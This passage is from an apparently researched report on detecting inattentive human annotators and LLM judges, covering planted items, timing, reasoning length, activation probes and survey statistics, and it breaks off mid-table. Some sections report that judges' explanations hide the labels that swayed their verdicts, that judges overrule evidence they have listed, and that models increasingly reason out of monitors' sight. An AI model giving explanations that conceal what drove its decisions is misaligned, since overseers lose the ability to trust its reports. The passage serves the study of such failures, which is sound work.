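Excluding people who fail can also change the makeup of the sample. In the political surveys that Shamon and Berning review, women, older people and better-educated people tended to fail less often, though most of the studies found only some of these differences significant. If the groups also hold different opinions, excluding those who fail shifts the result. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no differences by age or gender, but acknowledge that a more diverse sample might show some. Making people retry avoids the problem because nobody is excluded.

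Checks may also alter the answers that follow. Hauser and Schwarz showed in 2015 that people did better on reasoning puzzles just after a manipulation check. In one puzzle, people had to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five. The right answer is five minutes, though 100 is tempting. The check apparently taught people to expect trick questions. This is useful to researchers who want careful answers, but a problem for those who want to know how people ordinarily respond.

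The effect doesn't seem to extend to ordinary survey questions. When Hauser and colleagues put the check first instead of last, the distortions caused by option order and by offering "don't know" did not change noticeably, though they could have missed a small change. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, tested a 24-item questionnaire about helpful behaviour at work. In one experiment, with 451 people, some questionnaires contained two instructed items. In another, with 365 people, some participants answered a manipulation check first. Average scores on a seven-point scale hardly differed (5.64 with the instructed items and 5.54 without, and 5.33 against 5.29 in the other experiment). Tests of whether people understood the items in the same way showed a difference on only one item, in one experiment. Kung and colleagues warn against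 reading too much into a null result, especially as the items were simple. Shamon and Berning even conclude that their checks motivated respondents.

For LLM judges, only the objection about single moments applies fully. A developer can send each case as a separate request, so a planted case cannot influence the next verdict. With only one judge, there is no sample of people to distort. But a judge that passes one kind of planted item may still fail another, as Shamon and Berning's volunteers did.

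### Why instructed items say little about models

Language models almost never fail the attention checks that catch inattentive people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, gave an automated survey respondent 20 attention checks from published papers, 300 times each. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%) and made no errors on 18 of the 20 checks. It also made no errors on questions about impossible or very unlikely events, such as whether the respondent had visited the moon. The respondent used OpenAI's o4-mini, which is now much weaker than the best models.

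Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, dispute what this means for surveys. They argue that passing isolated checks is a much narrower achievement than going undetected on a platform that follows each account over time, and they criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. The dispute matters much less to users of LLM judges than to survey companies, because models passing isolated checks is enough to show that these checks won't separate attentive models from inattentive ones.

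People fail these checks by skipping text, but a language model processes all the text in its prompt. Developers also train it to follow instructions, so "choose option 2" is a very easy request. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* similarly argues that such checks worked when the main concern was human error.

Following an embedded instruction also doesn't show that a judge bases its verdicts on the case. If the developer adds the line "for this case, answer 'bad'" to the rubric, the judge that calls every response good may well obey, then go back to approving everything. This would show that the judge read the added line, but not whether its other verdicts depend on the responses.

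A well-built judge should fail an attention check that is planted as an instruction in the response it is grading. If judges obeyed such instructions, the writer of a response could ask for top marks. Usami and colleagues guarded against this in their experiments by telling the judges that the responses were untrusted data, not instructions.

Bogus items have a different weakness, because a model can answer them from general knowledge (for example, that February has no 30th day), which is also where prior-driven verdicts come from. A planted item for a judge should be one where the judge's usual expectations lead to the wrong verdict and the right one can be found only by reading the case.

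Instructed items can still show whether a text reached the judge at all. If a developer puts a code word at the end of a long document and the judge can't repeat it when asked, the software may have cut the document short.

### Identical and blank responses

A simple planted question for a judge that compares responses is a pair of identical responses. The right verdict is a tie, whatever the response's quality, so nobody has to label the pair. If the judge picks a winner, the choice must come from something other than a difference in content. Usami and colleagues call such a preference "dark current", after the faint current that a light sensor produces in the dark.

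The main study used 102 prompts from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that supplies better and worse answers to each prompt. They were drawn equally from six categories, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Two openly available models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, compared each better answer with an exact copy of itself under two judging prompts. The neutral one asked which response better answered the request, and the strict one told the model to name a winner only if it had a material advantage. Neither model ever preferred one copy to the other. With 102 identical pairs per model and judging prompt, this result is compatible with a true preference rate of up to about 2.9%.

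However, a judge that answers "tie" to everything would also pass. The researchers therefore had the models compare each better answer with a worse one of similar length, in both orders, for a total of 204 comparisons per model and prompt. They later repeated the whole procedure with two more models, Qwen3.8-flash-next and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge | Prompt | Winner named between duplicates | Better answer chosen | Tie | Worse answer chosen |
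|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 (82%) | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 120 (59%) | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 (87%) | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 162 (79%) | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | neutral | 0 of 102 | 185 (91%) | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | strict | 0 of 102 | 183 (90%) | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2 of 102 | 182 (89%) | 12 | 10 |
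| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0 of 102 | 177 (87%) | 15 | 12 |

(Qwen2.5-32B also gave one unreadable answer under the strict prompt.)

Qwen2.5-32B had a perfect score on the duplicates under both prompts, but when one answer was better, it chose that answer only 59% of the time under the strict prompt. Most of the pairs it no longer got right became ties, and its wrong choices fell by more than half. This looks like a shift in criterion, with the model requiring a clearer difference before it named a winner, although Usami and colleagues say the data can't establish whether its sensitivity stayed the same. A shift in criterion can't fully explain the results for Qwen3.6-35B, because its wrong choices increased along with its ties.

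Whether the strict prompt is worse for Qwen2.5-32B depends on how harmful a tie is compared with a wrong choice. If a wrong choice does 1 unit of harm, a tie does *t* units, and the unreadable answer counts as a wrong choice, the total harm is 35 + *t* with the neutral prompt and 17 + 67*t* with the strict prompt. The strict prompt is better if a tie does less than about 27% of the harm of a wrong choice. That might be true if ties go to a human reviewer, but it is unlikely if the system has to pick one response and can do no better than a coin toss after a tie.

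The model gpt-oss-120b showed the opposite pattern under the neutral prompt. It was good at finding the better answer but named a winner in two pairs of duplicate answers. The observed rate was only 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, above the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance.

A judge with a good average can also do badly on one kind of prompt. Usami and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3.5-35B, on 485 further prompts from the same benchmark. When shown two copies of the same answer, it never preferred one to the other, and it chose the better of two different answers in 86% of comparisons under the neutral prompt and 80% under the strict one. But on prompts that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, the figures were 59% and 38%. Ties count as misses here, so the model may not have preferred the worse answers even when it scored 38%.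 Still, a judge that always picked the first response would have scored 50%. A developer who uses a judge to check whether answers follow instructions would need planted items of that kind.

Blank responses test a different part of the system. In an earlier experiment, Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 40 pairs of identical ordinary responses, 40 pairs of empty responses and 40 pairs containing only spaces. The model declared a tie on all 40 ordinary pairs and picked a winner on all 80 blank ones. Averaging the three groups would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for ordinary pairs and 100% for blank ones. The 80 blank comparisons are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they used only two distinct prompts, each repeated 40 times.

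How much the blank pairs matter depends on whether the software rejects empty responses before they reach the judge. If it doesn't, a crashed model that returns nothing could win comparisons.

### Answers to another question

A planted item can also pair a question with a good answer to a different question. The answer is fluent, accurate and well organised, so a judge that doesn't compare it with the question will approve it. In reward-model notation, the item tests whether the score *r*(*x*, *y*) depends on the prompt *x* at all. This matters in practice because LLM judges have given high scores to irrelevant answers that were the same for every question.

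The item's difficulty depends on the choice of the other question. If the user asked about renewing a passport and the answer is about baking bread, a judge could reject it because the question and answer share hardly any words. An answer about replacing a lost passport is a better test, because the judge has to work out what the user wanted. The answer should still clearly fail, since a partly useful one has no obvious right verdict.

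When the judge compares two answers, the developer can pair the misplaced answer with a plain but correct one. If the judge prefers the misplaced answer because it is longer or better written, the developer learns both that the judge neglected the question and what cue it used instead. The same method works for other parts of a case. Lee and colleagues, for example, planted wrong reference answers.

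### Pairs shown in both orders

A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first or whichever comes second. Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals this. If it picks a winner both times, it has chosen either the same response twice or the same position twice. It may also pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other, or declare a tie in both.

Usami and colleagues applied this to the 60 pairs of equally good responses on which Llama-3.1-8B almost always chose by position. The expected verdict was a tie. The results for all three models show why the overall rate of naming a winner is a poor summary.

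| Judge | Verdicts that named a winner | Same response won twice | Same position won twice | Winner in one order only | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99% | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26% | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The percentage follows from the other columns:

share of verdicts that name a winner = (same response + same position + ½ × one order only) / 60.

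For Qwen2.5-32B, this is (0 + 5 + 10.5) / 60, or 26%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have nearly the same figure, but Qwen2.5-14B stuck to the same response in nearly half of the pairs, while Llama hardly ever did. Those 27 choices aren't necessarily mistakes. Two responses can meet the same requirements and still differ in clarity, and a judge that detected the difference would choose the same one each time.

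All three models had called every ordinary duplicate a tie in the earlier test, so duplicates alone would have missed these preferences for a position. A judge can recognise that two texts are identical without assessing either. It can't do that when the texts differ but neither is clearly better, so any preference for a position is more likely to show. Oppenheimer and colleagues drew a related lesson from surveys, that a check should resemble the questions around it.

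### Pairs with one known defect

The planted item closest to an AI judge's real work is a pair of responses, one with a defect the developer added. The developer can leave out something the user asked for, change a figure or break a working program. Crowdsourcing platforms test workers in a similar way with gold questions, which are tasks whose answers the platform already knows.

Usami and colleagues varied the size of the defect. They wrote responses to ten tasks with five requirements each, and the responses met anywhere from none to all five. When the worse response met one requirement fewer, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better one 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B 100% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 94% of the time. When the responses differed by all five requirements, every model always chose the better one.

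Llama's preference for a position helps explain its results. A judge that always chose the same position would be right half the time, so Llama's 61% is only a little better. Yet it was perfect when the defect was large, so it evidently can compare responses and falls back on position when it doesn't detect a difference. A developer who tested it only with large defects would conclude that it read everything carefully, while tests with only equal responses would suggest that it hardly read at all.

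The strict prompt involved a similar trade-off. Qwen2.5-32B no longer named any winners between equal responses, but it caught only 50% of single missing requirements, down from 94%, and called a tie when it missed one.

A planted item is useful only if its answer key is right. The RewardBench labels are judgments about which answer is better, and a judge may sometimes have good reason to disagree. For short computer programs, a researcher can prove which one is correct. Usami and colleagues built 96 small programming tasks, each with a limited set of possible inputs. Each task had two correct programs, written differently, and a faulty one. They ran every program on every allowed input, 155,880 runs in all, to confirm that the two correct programs always agreed and the faulty one went wrong at least once.

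Qwen3.8-flash-next, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-super judged these programs. None of them preferred one copy of a program to another, or one correct program to the other in either order. Qwen3.8-flash-next chose the correct program over the faulty one in 96% of comparisons under the neutral prompt and 95% under the strict one, and gpt-oss-120b always did. On these tasks, the models avoided false preferences and could still find real defects. But all 96 tasks came from eight simple templates, and the strict prompt was worded differently from the one in the RewardBench study, so the better results may not carry over to harder material.

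Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results. In a follow-up with 32 of the programming tasks, Usami and colleagues varied whether the judge saw a reference program that it wasn't allowed to choose. In one condition, Qwen3.8-flash-next declared a tie on all the pairs of equivalent programs and caught 92% of the faulty ones. In the other, it declared a tie on 86% and caught 98%. Developers should therefore plant items in the same prompt format that the judge uses for real cases, and test again when the format changes.

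They also need a rule for answers that the software can't parse. Another model, Devstral Small 2, wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting marks that the researchers' software rejected. Counting those answers as failures of attention would have mistaken a formatting problem for inattention, so the researchers reported no result for that model.

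## Response time, written reasoning and internal signals

Planting cases tests a judge only on the planted ones, whereas evidence about how the judge reached each verdict could cover every case, including those where nobody knows the right answer. For human annotators, the easiest evidence of this kind to collect is response time.

### Timing people

Survey software can record the time spent on each page without adding questions or telling respondents. Bowling and colleagues describe a convenient rule, which Huang and others proposed in 2012. It flags any page on which the respondent spent less than two seconds per item, so the cutoff for a page of 20 items is 40 seconds. The respondent's score is the number of flagged pages.

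Total time can hide rushed pages. Suppose someone answers three pages of 20 items in 30, 35 and 300 seconds, because the phone rang during the last page. The total is 365 seconds, or about six seconds per item, which looks careful, but the page times flag the first two pages as too fast. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which page time detected careless respondents better than total time did.

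Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong devised a measure for tests that works item by item. They called it response-time effort, and it is the share of items on which a person took longer than a threshold for rapid guessing:

response-time effort = (number of items that took longer than their threshold) / (number of items).

Separate thresholds matter when items differ in length. Suppose an annotator grades ten AI responses. Six are short, with a threshold of 10 seconds, and four are long, with a threshold of 40 seconds. If the annotator spends 20 seconds on each, the four long responses miss their threshold, and response-time effort is 6/10, or 0.6. With a threshold of 10 seconds for all ten, the score would be a perfect 1.

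Reasonable evidence links fast responses to carelessness. Bowling and colleagues consider time per page a well-supported measure and total time a moderately supported one. In Oppenheimer and colleagues' experiment, people who failed to follow the hidden instruction finished sooner, though they reported being as motivated as everyone else. But a difference between group averages doesn't provide a cutoff that sorts individuals correctly.

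Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The 2023 study suggests 1.5 seconds per item for short and medium-length survey items and two seconds for longer ones, and questions several paragraphs long need more. Two seconds would be far too low for grading AI outputs, since a 500-word response takes two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Bowling and colleagues recommend running a pilot study with highly motivated people, some of them told to answer carelessly, and setting the cutoff before analysing the main data. A developer could do the same with annotators by timing some who read every case and others who deliberately don't.

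A very short response time can show that an annotator didn't read the whole case, but even a well-chosen cutoff will flag some good annotators. An experienced programmer who sees a fatal error in the third line of a program doesn't need to read the other hundred. Slow answers are even harder to interpret. They don't show that the annotator read the case, because the annotator may have been watching television, or may have known about the timer and waited for it to run out.

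### Why a model's response time is uninformative

A standard model runs every token through the same layers, so Li's models could not have saved any computation by ignoring the abstracts. A judge that ignores a document therefore takes about as long to return a one-word verdict as one that relies on it.

Most of the variation in an AI judge's delay comes from how many other people are using the server, what hardware it has, how fast the network is, and whether the software can reuse work from an earlier case with the same rubric. The same judge might return the same verdict on the same case in half a second at night and five seconds at midday. A longer document adds to the delay, but the model has to process all of it whether or not it matters to the verdict.

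A judge that works as an agent, opening files and running programs, leaves a more useful record. If the log shows that it never opened the company's annual report, and nothing else supplied the contents, its verdict can't have depended on them. Like page times, the log can only rule out attention, since a judge can open a file and then disregard it.

### How much a judge writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The number of reasoning tokens is the nearest equivalent to a person's response time, because each token requires further computation. Hu and Wang found that models write more on harder problems, which gives this measure some support. A developer might flag any case on which an AI judge wrote much less than usual for similar cases.

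Written reasoning has become a weaker sign of effort as models have improved, because they can now do more without writing anything down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that in AISI's mathematics tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could manage only problems of about six minutes.

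The trend will probably continue. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without writing when their network predicts text more accurately, which is the goal of the first stage of training. Some changes to the network's design also improve reasoning without writing.

Suppose an AI judge has to check a calculation that would take a student ten minutes, and it approves the answer after writing one sentence. The developer could infer that an older model hadn't checked, but can no longer safely infer this about GPT-6 Astra. The evidence for this comes from mathematics, though, and a model that can solve equations without writing out the steps may still need to write when it compares two long documents.

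Long reasoning is not much better evidence that a judge attended to the case, because a judge can fill a page by restating the question and praising the response's style. How much a model writes also depends on how its developer trained it, so a length threshold set for one model won't suit another. More reasoning can even make a judge less faithful to the case, as it did when GPT-4o graded against Lee and colleagues' randomly swapped reference answers.

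### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

If a judge settles on a verdict before it starts to reason, the length of its reasoning doesn't matter much. Researchers have looked for this early commitment in what models write and in their internal states.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examines the written reasoning of models that judge conflicts between people. It defines early commitment as taking a side in the first third of the analysis, before giving adequate thought to the other side. The count leaves out any opening summary of the story, since many models start with one. Another language model classifies the analyses by looking for signs such as calling one person "selfish" at the outset or asking rhetorical questions that presuppose who is to blame.

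*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) uses internal states to study legal decisions, such as whether a government violated human rights. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, the method decodes the model's current decision from its hidden state, which is the set of numbers that represents the text at that point. If ℓ*ⱼ* is the decision decoded after sentence *j*, and *n* is the last sentence, the commitment step is

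*t*\* = the smallest *i* for which ℓ*ⱼ* = ℓ*ₙ* for every *j* from *i* to *n*.

Suppose there are eight sentences, and the decoded decisions are "violation", "no violation", and then "violation" six times. The commitment step is 3, and the last five sentences didn't change the decision. If the final sentence doesn't produce a confident decision, the commitment step is undefined.

Deciding on a verdict early is weaker evidence of inattention to the case in a language model than in a person. A juror who decides during the opening statements hasn't heard the witnesses, but a model that receives the whole case in its prompt has processed all of it before writing any reasoning. An early decision by the model therefore suggests that its written reasoning didn't determine the verdict, but the case still may have.

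A language model's hidden state can contain most of the information about its assessment of an answer before the model is asked to judge it. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear predictor to read from a model's hidden state whether a proposed answer was correct. The predictor had an AUC of 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, before any request to judge it. The AUC rose to 0.812 after the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" and was 0.818 just before the verdict.

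Once a judge has written out its reasoning, the probability of its verdict word is no longer a useful measure of doubt. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) examined the probabilities that one fact-checking judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to the possible verdict words when it was required to write its reasoning first. The chosen word had a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses, including the 57 where the judge took one side although the dataset labelled the evidence as conflicting. The judge had already stated its conclusion in the reasoning, and the verdict only repeated it.

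A developer therefore can't rely on the probability of the final word to detect small changes in a judge's assessment when the judge reasons first. One alternative is to run the judge several times on the same case, letting its reasoning vary, and count how often it reaches each verdict.

A more direct test of the reasoning is to cut it short. The developer stops the judge after, say, a quarter of its usual reasoning, asks for a verdict, and compares it with its verdict after reasoning in full. If the two nearly always match, the rest of the reasoning makes little difference to the verdict.

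*SLMJury* (2026) compares verdicts from small models given either 10 or 8,192 tokens for their whole response. Models that always reason first spend all 10 tokens on reasoning and never reach a verdict, so the developer has to close the reasoning for them before asking for one. The prompt for quick verdicts also tells the judge to focus only on the final answer, so that instruction, rather than the missing reasoning, could be why a quick verdict differs from a reasoned one.

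Neither result settles whether the judge attended to the case. If the verdict stays the same after the cut, the judge may have used the evidence before it started writing. If the verdict changes, the reasoning affected it, but may have led the judge away from the evidence, as it did with GPT-4o and the swapped reference answers.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Many judges give reasons for their verdicts. Reading a few to check whether the judge considered the case is much like asking survey respondents how carefully they answered. Bowling and colleagues leave such self-reports out of their recommended methods because self-reports work only if inattentive people answer that question carefully and honestly.

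Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether judges' explanations mention what influenced their verdicts. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked them to choose one response from each pair and give a brief reason. The researchers added invented labels after the responses. In one version, the labels dated the first response to 2025 and the second to 1950. In another, they swapped the dates and changed nothing else. A judge that went only by the text would choose the first response equally often in both versions.

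| Judge | Material | First response chosen when dated 2025 | First response chosen when dated 1950 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | answers | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| GPT-4o | stories | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | answers | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | stories | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

The pairs were the same in both versions, so a difference of 30 points means that at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts changed. Authorship labels also had an effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, but 44% when they were reversed. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the other to a language model, but only 61% when they were reversed. No explanation in any condition mentioned a label. The judges instead cited qualities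 such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

A judge could reasonably take dates into account, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but it should then have given that as a reason. The output format is a better explanation for the omission. The prompt asked for the choice first and the reason second, so the judges wrote each explanation when it could no longer affect the verdict. Judges that reason before choosing might disclose more of what influenced them.

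A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The explanations seldom mentioned the labels that had the strongest effects, but there were exceptions. On the general-knowledge answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, though swapping the dates still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, the two models mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of explanations, though their choices moved by 31 and 29 points. Claude 3 Haiku's choices moved by 71 points on the stories, and it never mentioned the dates.

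These are all older models. Newer ones may be less susceptible to such labels, but their explanations won't necessarily be more complete. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. A developer has good reason to investigate when an explanation cites something irrelevant, but learns little about what produced the verdict when it cites only sensible reasons.

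### Judges that overrule evidence they have listed

An explanation can also contain the right evidence and still not match the verdict. Xu studied this in fact-checking, where the judge receives a claim with a set of evidence and chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. The 285 claims came from AVeriTeC, a public fact-checking dataset, which labels 150 of them as having conflicting evidence.

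One of these claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but includes a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu calls this error "Cherry-pick Override", because the judge has evidence on both sides but its verdict reflects only one.

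Four newer models made the same error on 21% to 48% of the conflicting claims, with a prompt that made the right verdict easy to choose. The prompt included a detailed description of when to answer "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce such cases to one side, and three worked examples. With a neutral description of the four verdicts, the error rates rose to 59% to 64%.

To test whether the judges had missed the conflict, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence in a new conversation and asked whether the evidence included both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had taken one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They rarely reported a conflict on one-sided claims that they had judged correctly (7.5% and 11.6%). The other two models often failed to report a conflict even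 when they had answered "conflicting", so Xu draws no conclusion about them. Because the question directs the model to look for a conflict, a model could find one that it had not noticed when it gave its verdict.

In another experiment, the judges had to list the evidence for and against each claim before they gave a verdict. The table shows how often they took one side on the 150 conflicting claims.

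| Judge | Took one side without making a list | Took one side after making a list | Of these, had listed evidence for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

Making a list reduced the errors of three of the four judges, so what a judge writes can affect its verdict. But the judges also answered "conflicting" more often when the evidence was one-sided, which offset part of the improvement. In about two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still made, the judge had just written down evidence against its own verdict. It had usually listed more than one opposing item (the median was two).

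Overruling evidence can be correct. Courts do it whenever the other side's case is stronger, and "conflicting" is the right verdict only if the evidence on both sides is substantial. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well overall, but the dataset's creators did not report agreement on conflicting claims. Xu began an independent human review but did not finish it. Some of the judges' one-sided verdicts may therefore be defensible. Even so, a developer who finds the relevant evidence in a judge's explanation can't assume that the judge gave it any weight in the verdict.

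The judges also often returned "supported" or "refuted" when the right verdict was "not enough evidence". On a second dataset, three of the four did this more often than they took sides on conflicting claims. A general tendency to give a definite verdict would explain both errors better than a specific difficulty with conflicting evidence. Xu suggests, without testing it, that training could cause this tendency, because tests that count only right answers reward a lucky guess more than an admission of doubt.

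### What a judge's activations contain

With access to a model's weights, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process the text. Veikherman and colleagues used a probe on activations to show that models often encode a visual detail and then answer as if it weren't there. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, applied the idea to judges that compare two responses.

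In the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, the response that looks better is actually worse. The verdicts of 50 openly available models agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged both orders of presentation to cancel any preference for a position. A probe trained on the same models' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

The probe's score greatly overstates how much information about quality the judges' activations contained. On this benchmark the worse response tends to be longer, and always choosing the shorter one gives 79.9% agreement, so the probe could have learned little more than to prefer shorter responses. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's agreement fell to 68.6%. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 50.7%. The activations therefore contained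 some information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

Probes were most useful where surface features misled the judge. Across eight benchmarks, they brought a larger improvement where length better predicted the human label (a rank correlation of 0.90). They brought no improvement on two further tasks, in which judges scored one response at a time against a rubric. Average agreement over the eight benchmarks was 57.7% for the judges' ordinary verdicts, 62.5% after averaging over both orders of the responses, and 69.4% for a simple probe. Averaging the orders thus achieved part of the gain without human labels or access to the model's internals.

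A judge may also form a sound assessment and then report it wrongly. Jang and colleagues kept each question and proposed answer the same but changed how the model had to respond. For example, they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, or told the model to use "No" to mean correct. These changes reduced the AUC of the verdicts by an average of 0.127.

To recover the underlying assessment, they started with a linear predictor, which multiplies the hidden state *h* by a set of weights *w* to produce a score. They then compared hidden states for the same input under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight, which represent how the model has to answer and not what it thinks of the input. If the columns of a matrix *E* hold these directions, the corrected weights are

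*w*′ = (*I* − *EE*ᵀ)*w*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The correction removes the part of the predictor that depends on the form of the answer. When the question was whether the answer was incorrect, the model's verdicts had an AUC of 0.665 and the original predictor 0.650, but the corrected predictor reached 0.802. A judge can therefore read the case and assess it reasonably well, yet return a wrong verdict because it mishandles the instructions for answering.

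Circuit studies try to find where this happens by tracing which parts of a network carry a decision. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Researchers gave five models pairs of cases that deserved different ratings, such as one sentence pair with the same meaning and another with different meanings. They then replaced activations from one run with those from the other and measured how much of the difference in ratings each connection within the model carried. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer carried nearly all of the difference. Ratings and yes-or-no answers relied on a shared set of components in the middle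 and later layers, followed by separate components for each format. In four of the five models, disabling the shared components ruined the judgments but harmed factual knowledge no more than disabling a random set of the same size. In Gemma 3 12B, it harmed performance on one of the knowledge tests more than disabling the random set did.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that these models form much the same assessment whatever the format, and that the inconsistency arises when they convert it into an answer. A developer without access to a model's internals can check for this problem by asking the judge for its verdict in two formats. If it rates a response highly but answers "No" when asked whether the response is good, at least one of those answers doesn't reflect its assessment.

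Mukherjee and Sitaram warn that a probe may recover information the judge did not use. They have evidence that a probe can decode some information from the judge's activations and that changing the activations changes the verdict, but not that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict.

Decoding doesn't establish that a judge attended to the case, because a probe can pick up information that the model never computed, as Laubrock's word-counting classifier suggested. In the company report example, a judge's activations may encode that profits rose just because the report contains those words. A probe trained on correct verdicts could compare this with the summary and detect the error, even if the judge never compared them and answered from its belief about the company.

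Changing the activations provides stronger but still inconclusive evidence. By copying activations from a different case, Mukherjee and Sitaram could typically reverse a judge's verdict from about 58% of the way through the network, before the verdict became readable at about 91%. This shows that those activations can determine the verdict, but not which information in them normally does. The judges whose verdicts they could reverse earliest were no more likely to benefit from a probe (a correlation of 0.06).

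Circuit tracing comes closer because it traces how a difference between two cases leads to a difference in their ratings. It therefore has nothing to trace when a judge gives a good response and a bad one exactly the same rating, which is the clearest sign of inattention and is visible from the ratings alone.

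## Suspicious patterns across many answers

A developer with enough ratings can look for inattention in the ratings themselves, without planted items, timers or access to a model's internals. Survey researchers do this by computing statistics on each person's answers after the survey closes. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it assumes that careless answers form different patterns from careful ones.

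### Four statistics from survey research

Suppose five annotators rate the same ten AI responses from 1 to 5. The fifth response is beautifully written but contains a fatal error.

| Annotator | Ratings | Longest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every response | 4 2 5 4 1 3 4 5 2 4 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Always marks 4 | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Moves up and down the scale | 1 2 3 4 5 4 3 2 1 2 | 1 | 1.34 |
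| Marks at random | 2 5 1 1 4 3 5 2 4 1 | 2 | 1.62 |
| Goes by polish | 4 2 5 4 5 3 4 5 2 4 | 1 | 1.14 |

The longest run is the largest number of identical answers in a row. It exposes straightlining, the habit of marking the same answer throughout. The standard deviation measures how much one person's answers vary:

*s* = √( Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1) ),

where *x̄* is the person's average over *n* answers. The first annotator's ratings average 3.4, and their squared differences from that average add up to 16.4, so *s* = √(16.4/9) ≈ 1.35. Both statistics single out the annotator who always marks 4, but neither separates the one who moves up and down the scale from the one who reads everything.

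A consistency index checks whether a person's answers fit together. The researcher finds pairs of items that people tend to answer alike, usually with a correlation above 0.6 across the sample. Each person's index is the correlation, across those pairs, between their answers to the first item and their answers to the second. It should be strongly positive for an attentive person and near zero for someone who marks at random. The same method works with pairs that people tend to answer in opposite ways, except that an attentive person's index should be strongly negative.

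Mahalanobis distance, *D*, measures how far a person's answers are from the typical profile:

*D*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*).

Here *x* lists the person's answers, *m* lists the average answer to each item, and *S* is the covariance matrix, which records how much the answers to each item vary and which items' answers rise and fall together. With a single item, *D* is the number of standard deviations between the person's answer and the average. With several items, an unusual combination of answers raises *D* even if each answer is common on its own.

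In *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues calculated how artificial careless patterns would rank among 874,434 real 50-item personality questionnaires. Every statistic they used failed to detect at least one kind of careless pattern.

| Statistic | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run | The same answer throughout | Up-and-down patterns, random answers |
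| Low standard deviation | The same answer throughout | Patterns that use the whole scale, random answers |
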